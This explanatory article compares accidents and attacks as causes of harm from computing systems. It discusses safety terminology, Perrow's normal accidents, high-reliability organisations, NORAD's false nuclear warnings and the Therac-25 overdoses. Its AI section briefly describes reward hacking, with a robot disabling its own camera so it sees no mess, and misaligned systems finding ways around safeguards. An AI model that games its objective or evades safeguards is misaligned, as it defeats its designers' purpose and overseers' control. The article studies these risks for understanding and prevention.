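# Accidents and attacks as causes of large-scale harm from computing systems, and the research on preventing accidents

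## What the claim says, and what counts as an accident

Computing systems run hospital equipment, aircraft, power stations and payment networks, and when they go wrong they can injure people or stop essential services across a country. An accident is harm of this kind that nobody involved intended. An attack is harm that someone deliberately causes to a computing system or with one. Many safety engineers think accidents are the most likely way for computing systems to cause a catastrophe, and AI researchers took up a related concern in the 2010s. Whether accidents are the more likely cause affects how governments and companies divide their effort between careful design and defence against intruders, although some measures do both.

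### Three versions of the claim

People who call accidents the greater danger may mean any of three things. The frequency claim is that accidents are the most common cause of serious computing failures. The harm claim is that accidents have so far done more damage than attacks, in lives or in money. The forecast is that a future catastrophe is more likely to come from an accident than from an attack.

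Even if most failures are accidents, accidents may not cause most of the harm. Suppose a country records 1,000 serious failures in ten years, of which 950 are accidents and 50 are attacks. Each costs $1 million, except for one attack that costs $5 billion. Accidents then make up 95% of the events but only about 16% of the losses. Without that one attack, they would make up about 95% of the losses as well. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when a few rare events account for most of the total. Data from a decade without any of those events give a misleading picture of such losses.

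Even a complete record of past harm would not settle how much harm accidents and attacks will cause in future. On 4 May 1991 a farmer burying a cow cut a fibre-optic cable and put twenty American air-traffic control centres out of action. The computer scientist Peter Neumann (1997), in *Computer Security in Aviation*, used this case and similar ones to argue that someone could have caused many past accidents on purpose. Attacks had done limited damage up to then, which Neumann attributed to luck. On this view, the accident record partly shows what attackers could do but have not yet tried. However, a catastrophic attack requires someone with both the wish and the means to carry it out, while an accident can happen on any working day without either.

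### The basic terms, followed through one example

Engineers take much of their vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of work on terminology a committee began in 1980. A hypothetical hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein shows how the terms fit together.

The pump's software holds a table of maximum doses. The safe limit for the painkiller is 5 milligrams an hour, but a technician has typed 50. That wrong number is a *fault*, the cause of later trouble. For eight months nurses order between 2 and 4 milligrams an hour, so no order reaches the limit and nobody notices the error. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault in this condition dormant. It is also called a *latent defect*, a flaw that goes unnoticed until particular conditions trigger it. Throughout those months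 the wrong limit also poses a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, in this case a single mistyped order.

A nurse means to enter 4.0 but enters 40. The pump compares 40 with 50 and marks the order as safe. The fault is now active, and the false "safe" in the pump's memory is an *error*, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. No drug has flowed yet. If the nurse rereads the screen and cancels the order, the error disappears without consequence, as many errors do. If the nurse presses start, the pump delivers ten times the intended dose without sounding an alarm. This is a *failure*, the point at which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.

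If a colleague walks past a minute later and stops the pump, the event is a *near miss*, meaning it could have caused serious harm but ended in time. If nobody stops the pump and the patient is injured, the event is an *accident*.

Suppose instead that an intruder on the hospital network had set the limit to 50 and the dose to 40 in order to injure the patient. The sequence inside the pump would be the same, but the event would be an *attack*, because someone meant the harm. The intruder might also have found the technician's slip and used it, without needing to change the limit. Avižienis and colleagues call an internal fault a vulnerability if it lets an outside fault, such as a nurse's slip or an intruder's command, do harm. They add that the flaw behind a typical software break-in is an ordinary, unintended programming mistake. Many attacks therefore depend on an earlier accident in development,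 and work that removes such mistakes reduces the danger of both accidents and attacks.

An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. If the technician had copied the figure of 50 from an incorrect hospital guideline, the pump would have met its specification. Avižienis and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the specification described the pump's purpose wrongly. They concede that such failures are "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only from their consequences.

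Their definition of an accidental fault is too narrow for a comparison with attacks. They observe that some very harmful mistakes come from people or whole organisations without the competence for the job, and they class these separately from accidental faults. A board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which kind a mistake was. The distinction matters for blame, but an incompetent technician who makes a mistake intends no more harm than a competent one who does, so a comparison with attacks should count both mistakes as accidents.

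"Catastrophe" also has more than one meaning. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude, and by that definition one death caused by a pump qualifies. People who make the forecast usually mean something much larger, such as mass casualties or the loss of services that a whole country depends on.

### Safety engineering and security engineering

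Safety engineers guard against chance and mistakes, while security engineers guard against an opponent who studies the defences and adapts to them, so the two calculate risk differently.

The pump's dose limit, once corrected, might fail to stop 1 dangerous order in 1,000, and a second nurse's check might miss 1 in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Much of safety engineering relies on multiplying probabilities this way. The calculation doesn't hold against an intruder, who can choose a drug whose limit is wrong and a night when only one nurse is on duty. For that order, the chance that both safeguards fail is close to 1, whatever their long-run averages. Neumann made the same point about computer break-ins, which often exploit several weaknesses at once and in many cases are not much harder to carry out as a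 result.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures can also mislead when the failures are accidental. In 1986 the seven trunk lines connecting New England to the rest of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, all ran through one cable, and a single cut at White Plains, New York, severed them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards or copies at the same time. The remedy is to look for shared causes. This is necessary against an attacker too, but it isn't sufficient, because the attacker will look for any that remain.

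Past rates are also a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks. A pump that has failed once in a million hours will probably keep failing at about that rate while its design and surroundings stay the same. But attack rates can jump. Neumann noted in 1997 that once someone posts a sophisticated attack method, people with little understanding of it can use it too.

The fields overlap a good deal in practice. A malfunction in CTSS, MIT's first time-sharing system, once caused a security breach by displaying the entire password file to users as the message of the day. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposes a single definition that covers safety and security, and she distinguishes both from reliability. That distinction is needed because the pump can reliably deliver overdoses if the limit in its table is wrong.

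### Where the claim comes from

The best-known collection of cases is Neumann's. In June 1983, while preparing for a panel on computers and human safety, he reviewed past issues of *Software Engineering Notes*, the newsletter he edited, and circulated a list of the most interesting mishaps. *Computer Disasters* (Neumann, 1983) includes an F-16 that flipped upside down in simulation when it crossed the equator and an F-18 that crashed because its software lacked one exception condition. It also includes embezzlements, among them a $10.2 million theft from the bank Security Pacific.

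Two years later he opened the RISKS Forum, an email digest to which readers sent reports of computer failures. He edited 3,195 issues, according to The Star's obituary, *Peter G. Neumann, who warned of computer security risks, dies at 93* (2026). The digest also provided material for his 1995 book, *Computer-Related Risks*, and for a running catalogue of one-line summaries.

That catalogue is weaker support for the frequency claim than its size suggests. *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2015) lists accidents and attacks together, marking intentional human misuse with a capital H and accidental misuse or other inadvertence with a small h. The longest section, about fourteen of some seventy pages, covers security problems. Neumann also warned that some incidents needed further study, that a few were of doubtful authenticity, and that the list held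 mainly cases already public. Readers sent in the incidents that struck them. A collection made this way can show that a great many kinds of accident happen, but not what share of all failures are accidents.

The idea of accidents entered machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. They also gave a broader definition, in which a designer has a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. They sorted the problems by where the process goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

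The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for speed and tidiness, it may knock over a vase while crossing the room (a negative side effect) or switch off its own camera so that it detects no mess (reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose). The objective may also be right but impractical to check often. For example, the robot should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The learning process can also cause accidents. The robot may experiment by using a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits it learned in the office to a factory where they are dangerous.

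Amodei and colleagues chose such everyday examples because they thought arguments about superintelligent machines tended towards imprecise speculation. They expected accidents to matter more as systems gained autonomy and direct control over physical processes. They named security as a separate problem that deserved support. The paper defines accidents and sets out a research programme, but it does not compare the two problems or rank accidents above attacks.

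Five years later, Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote *AI Accidents*, a brief for policymakers published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The brief uses a framework from the safety team at the AI company DeepMind to describe three kinds of failure, and illustrates them with invented scenarios, most of which are based on real incidents.

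- In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. Driverless taxis take a singer's face on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian, brake hard and cause thousands of collisions.
- In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. A utility's software chases high electricity prices through a heatwave and runs the turbines until they break, because nobody included wear in its objective.
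- In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Dispatchers watch ambulance software send a whole city's patients to a few hospitals, and leave it alone because its odd decisions have worked out before.

In the brief, Arnold and Toner observed that most AI was then used in lower-stakes settings such as news feeds and advertising. Their argument was about what would happen once it moved into critical systems. They listed conditions that would make accidents worse, including competitive pressure, systems that run too fast for people to intervene, and the use of one model in many places, so that a single flaw affects all of them at once. They wrote that the risks of deliberate misuse were real and asked for accidents to receive urgent attention as well, which is a much more modest claim than the forecast.

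### Cases that are hard to sort

Some events fit the definitions badly, and any count of accidents and attacks depends on what the counter does with them.

The pump's manufacturer might learn of a security flaw and send out a fix overnight, without the usual tests, that freezes every pump in the country. The freeze would be an accident, because nobody intended it. But the manufacturer would have hurried only because of the threat of attack, so an analyst measuring the harm attackers cause to society would have reason to count the losses as harm from attacks.

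A different difficulty arises when a display misleads an operator. In August 1985 a leak at a Union Carbide plant injured 135 people. According to Neumann (1985), in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, the plant's computer program could not yet recognise the chemical involved, aldicarb oxime, and the operator misread the results as a sign of methyl isocyanate, the gas released in the Bhopal disaster. This was an accident by any definition, but recording it as "human error" leaves out the program's role. Neumann later complained that investigators often blame pilots and controllers for problems that began in the system or its interface. He also warned that deliberate acts can pass for accidents. If a saboteur had altered the readings at the plant, the operator might have seen the same screen.

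In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents steal the code of a military targeting system and paint patterns on school buses so that the software labels the buses as enemy vehicles. Air strikes then kill 140 children. The brief classes this as a robustness failure, which it treats as a kind of AI accident, but judged by intent it is an attack that exploits the system's fragility.

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. In another of the brief's scenarios, a chip factory sets its software to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line, and the software overheats and ruins the machines that make the chips, because a line with nothing to package can never stop unexpectedly. This is an accident because no person wanted it to happen. Researchers use the term misalignment when an AI system consistently pursues something its developers did not intend. Although no human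 intends the resulting harm, a capable misaligned system may find ways around safeguards, and engineers then face something close to the adaptive opponent found in security work. Partly for that reason, some researchers doubt that it is useful to divide AI risk into accident and misuse, the deliberate use of a working system to do harm.

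## Theories of why complex systems fail, and the record of false nuclear warnings

In March 1979 more than half of the core of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the plant's organisation for the presidential commission that investigated the accident. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then a book developed his argument that some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. A group of researchers at Berkeley replied that certain organisations run dangerous technologies for long periods with hardly any serious accidents. If Perrow is right, better care cannot remove the danger of accidents in the most complex computing systems, whereas the Berkeley group's view implies that the danger depends largely on who runs the system and how.

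### Normal accident theory

Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island at about the same time. Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that three had happened before and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived saw what was happening and, according to Perrow, saved the rest of the core.

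Perrow traced the accident to two properties of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily observe. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, unlike an assembly line. The second is tight coupling, in which one part's failure reaches others too fast for people to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a department can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Perrow expected unavoidable accidents only in systems with both properties, among which he included nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, chemical plants and space missions. He called these accidents "system accidents" or "normal accidents".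 By "normal" he meant unavoidable in the long run, and he stressed that such accidents are rare.

On this theory, adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A backup can also lead people to take more risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers approved its launch in cold weather partly because a second rubber seal backed up the first, but when the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too.

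Perrow also argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But he thought a complex system needs local discretion, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of small failures that combine in unexpected ways. He doubted that an organisation could have both. He recommended abandoning or shrinking the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

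Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. He later reviewed Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill and concluded that none was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He described accidents in which a component fails as "vastly more frequent" and thought people could prevent them. In his account, these accidents continue because managers press for output, investigators with an interest in the result blame operators, and the public bears much of the losses.

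It is also hard to say which systems the theory applies to. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, but conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred their positions partly from how often they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues quote this admission and add that the chart predicts accidents poorly. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous corner, yet airliners very rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow rated much lower, has a long history of deaths. Leveson and colleagues also object that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, so two plants in the same industry may differ greatly. A study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker (1999), which measured complexity and coupling directly, gives Perrow some support.

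### High-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began by studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, Roberts used the term high-reliability organisation for those that could have failed catastrophically many times but did not. She judged them by relative measures, such as collisions per movement, and did not require a perfect record.

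The group studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. The carriers were the hardest case because crews landed jets on a short, moving runway beside fuel and live bombs, and almost the entire crew changed every forty months or so. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) attributed the Navy's success to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to set rank aside. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and faced no punishment for a false alarm.

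Their best-documented example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. For each landing, crews set four engines by hand to match the aircraft's weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people listened on the communication channels for anything out of place. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate of serious errors at about one in a million settings.

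The psychologist Karl Weick later shifted attention from structures to habits of mind. According to Psych Safety's summary, the central idea of *Organizing for High Reliability*, a 1999 paper by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, is "collective mindfulness", a reliability that people have to keep re-creating in their daily work. The habits Weick listed include preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations and close attention to front-line work. The school answered Perrow's dilemma by arguing that an organisation can centralise its values and training and leave decisions to the people nearest the danger.

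Leveson and colleagues question how widely these findings apply. The researchers chose their cases for good safety records, so they cannot show from those cases that the observed practices produced the records. The cases also had unusual advantages. Staff knew almost everything technical about their work, the technology changed slowly, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier could postpone flying in bad weather with little harm. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that mistakes do not spread, which makes their system a poor test of what happens under tight coupling.

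The sailor's power to stop a landing works because aborting is nearly always safe when the sky around the ship is empty. Leveson and colleagues note that at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Rochlin and colleagues saw that the carriers' performance depended on favourable conditions. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher. *Organizing for Reliability*, which looks back on the original research, adds that the flight decks and other units studied did not necessarily represent the organisations around them.

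### What layers of defence multiply to

Both schools discuss backups and checks. The best-known model of how these fail comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes. Some are latent defects left by designers and managers, and others are slips by people at work that day. Usually a later slice covers the hole in an earlier one. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, the holes in this model shift and change shape over time, and an accident happens when they line up through every slice.

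Suppose a plant has three safeguards against a dangerous event, and each fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose that a tenth of the first safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut or a wrong figure in a shared database. That cause alone makes all three fail together one time in 1,000 (1/100 × 1/10). The remaining independent failures add less than one in a million, so the total is still about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming that all failures are independent.

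| Situation | Three safeguards fail together | With a fourth of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| A tenth of failures share one cause that defeats every safeguard | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| An attacker who can defeat each safeguard | close to certain | close to certain |

A fourth safeguard therefore adds almost no protection against accidents if the shared cause defeats it too, whereas making the shared cause half as likely halves the danger. The carriers' arresting gear follows this logic. Separate teams set the four engines in separate compartments, so all four can be set wrongly together only if the tower gives them the wrong setting, and the Navy placed further independent checks there. Researchers have tested by experiment whether safeguards built from software fail independently.

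If an attacker can defeat every safeguard, multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities no longer gives the chance of a disaster, as with the hospital pump. The expected rate of disasters then depends on how often someone with the means decides to try. If that happens once in twenty years, the plant can expect a disaster about once in twenty years, whether the accident calculation gave one in 1,000 or one in a million. Extra layers still help if they make an attack harder or riskier, either because each takes a different skill or kind of access to defeat or because each gives the defenders another chance to notice an intruder.

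It is hard to tell a safe plant from a much less safe one by a good record alone. If the true rate of joint failure is one in 1,000 demands, a plant still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands without one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 demands without a joint failure, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. But conditions may change. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedure because shortcuts save time and nothing bad happens. Confidence in the defences then grows with each year without an accident, even though the defences are getting weaker.

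### Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal to test whether normal accident theory or high-reliability research explained each one better. The arsenal seemed to support the high-reliability school, since it had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion or war.

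According to Perrow's summary, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective. Units frequently failed to learn from accidents, or drew harmful lessons, because their own interests, the pressure to perform and "macho" values outweighed safety. Sagan also thought that redundancy could do more harm than good. One of his cases was the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bomber was there partly to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of signal meant an attack or a fault. If the bomber had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded, the backup itself could have produced the signs of a Soviet strike.

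Perrow had an obvious interest in this result, and others read the evidence differently. Leveson and colleagues describe Sagan's collection of near misses as masterful but point out that it supports two opposite explanations. Either the country came very close to disaster and was lucky, or its defences were strong enough to prevent disaster even when so many things went wrong. A near miss shows that some barriers failed and at least one held. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing which barrier held and whether anyone had designed it for that purpose.

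### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three false warnings of nuclear attack are recorded in enough detail to ask that question. Two arose at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars then tracked the missile, so that one physical effect could be checked against another. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, described three levels of response. Duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference to examine unclear data. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but none had ever taken place.

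At the lower levels, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 to examine signs of a possible threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, caused by a decaying rocket body, a Soviet training launch and the two computer failures described below.

On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers, and the displays showed a mass missile attack. A telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to ring Carter when he heard that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD had been testing software on the same system that watched for attacks. It later built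 a separate $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. They still ordered bomber crews to start their engines so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command post also received warnings. The duty officer there convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standard procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. By the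 time it took off, NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was happening.

The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. Three days later, while they were trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred, and bomber crews started their engines a second time.

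According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the displays within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of the line checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews.

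On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Most of this account comes from recollections published after the Soviet Union collapsed, so its details are less certain than those of the American cases.

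### Whether the checks worked or luck did

The senators had no doubt that in June 1980 the machines had produced false information, that people had judged it correctly, and that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". GAO wrote that the same series of false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". It also considered the failures of 1979 and 1980 preventable, and blamed them on mistakes in procedure and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. Perrow's definition of a normal accident excludes a preventable failure of one chip.

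Perrow's point about safeguards nonetheless fits both American cases. Software testing and line checks are meant to make a warning system dependable, but in these cases they caused the false warnings. The second June alarm came from the attempt to diagnose the first. In its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO acknowledged NORAD's corrections but reported that false events had not stopped.

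The high-reliability school can point out that staff ended the alarms by using a check designed into the system. Command posts received data from the satellites, and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles, on lines that bypassed NORAD's computers. The check had gaps, because the other radars reported only to NORAD, and the other posts relied on NORAD to process that data. Officers also could not use the best safety habit of aircraft carriers, where a sailor can stop a landing because stopping is safe. An officer with three minutes of ambiguous data has no safe option, because ignoring a real attack would be disastrous and starting bomber engines might look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

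A comparison of the three incidents suggests that luck played some part. On 3 June 1980 officers had three reasons to doubt the warning, but two of them existed only because the chip produced nonsense. In November 1979 the test data resembled a plausible attack, so officers depended much more on comparing the warning with the sensors. In 1983 a sensor was the source of the error, and the early judgement relied on radars detecting nothing and on one officer's view of what an attack would look like. Each fault weakened a different defence, but none defeated them all, partly because the designers used independent sensors. The designers could not control which faults would occur, or whether one would occur during a crisis, when officers would have had more reason to believe a false warning.

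Four threat assessments are too few to settle the matter. None of them led to a missile attack conference, but that would happen about one time in sixteen even if each had a 50% chance of leading to one.

An intruder with control of NORAD's message equipment could have made the false warning harder to dismiss by sending all the command posts the same plausible numbers in place of random 2s. Sensor data would still have contradicted those numbers, unless the intruder had reached the sensors as well. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who were effective but somewhat confused in June 1980, would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An enemy who knew about such faults might cause one on purpose.

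### Normal accidents and AI

In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that many uses of AI are prone to the kind of accident Perrow described and that regulators should plan for such accidents. AI systems resemble Perrow's examples because designers often cannot trace how a trained model reaches its outputs, and a model connected to other software can act faster than its supervisors can follow.

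Williams and Yampolskiy turned the idea into a scoring method. An analyst lists everything an AI system can affect, directly or through other equipment, and rates the coupling and the complexity of the interactions around it. The analyst also records how long an output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how often they look, and how easily they could correct a fault. Automated share trading scores badly on time because it can go from normal to disastrous before anyone notices. To estimate the worst damage an accident could do, the analyst imagines a human adversary using the AI component to do as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy treat that damage as an upper limit and expect almost all accidents to do much less, so their method assumes that the same equipment is more dangerous when someone intends harm.

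Williams and Yampolskiy apply Perrow's warning about safeguards to tools that explain an AI system's behaviour. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that a misleading explanation of a fault can likewise be worse than an alarm with no explanation. However, their scores have the same weakness as Perrow's chart. They accept that the ratings are partly subjective and that finer divisions of coupling would probably become arbitrary. For a convincing test, analysts would have to score systems in advance and then compare the scores with the accidents that follow.

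Greater autonomy may also increase the risk of both accidents and attacks. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect that the more independently an assistant can act, the more room there will be for accidents from misunderstood instructions and for serious misuse. Tight coupling could have a similar effect, since damage can spread too fast for people to stop, whether it began with a mistake or an intruder.

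None of these theories gives a rate of accidents. Some critics of Perrow, whom Williams and Yampolskiy quote, reply that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident may take longer to happen than the system will exist. That reply is fair for a single plant but weaker for many. If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 years of operation, a plant that runs for forty years has a 0.4% chance of one, but 400 such plants would together run for 16,000 years and could expect one or two. A widely used AI model runs in far more than 400 copies, all with the same flaws.

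Even if we knew how often systems fail, we would not know how often they cause catastrophes. Perrow noted that hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, yet there had been only one. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some other condition, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood. Perrow had also feared that computer date errors at the start of 2000 might set off failures around the world. Engineers repaired many systems in advance, and the failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

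## Accident investigations of Therac-25, the Patriot battery and the Boeing 737 MAX

Theories such as Perrow's describe how complex systems tend to fail, but they can't show what went wrong in a particular machine. Investigators have worked that out in unusual detail for three systems. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had coding errors in its programs. The Patriot missile defence battery's clock became less accurate the longer it ran. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, a new flight control function worked as Boeing had specified, but the specification was unsafe.

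### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating tumours, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven in the United States and Canada. The fullest account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructs the events from lawsuits, government records and letters.

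The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as high as electron treatment did. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the high-current beam came on, the beam reached the patient at full strength.

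An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the equipment was in a safe state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion but gave no justification for the figure.

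On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields, all within eight seconds. The screen showed that the beam was ready.

The machine needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. Several tasks in the program ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables. After the operator entered "x", one task looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets. It was supposed to keep checking for changes, but a programming mistake switched off the check after the first magnet, so the task did not detect her correction. Another task detected the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine was then ready to fire a beam set for X-rays through equipment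 meant for electrons. Programmers call this a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once.

When the operator started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine's side explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. According to *Medical Devices*, a later book appendix on the case, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so the display showed a dose of only 6 units out of the 202 requested. The machine also classed the fault as a minor pause, which the operator was used to seeing. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck the patient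 again as he was trying to get off the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

The doctors had prescribed 180 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault, so the centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he explained that the operator had to type quickly.

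The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. A variable in the program recorded whether the turntable's position still needed checking, and zero meant that it did not. While the program waited for the set-up to finish, it ran the same routine several hundred times and added one to this variable on each pass. The variable occupied one byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the variable was at zero. The machine fired at full energy with the mirror in the beam's path, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed value on each pass instead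 of adding one.

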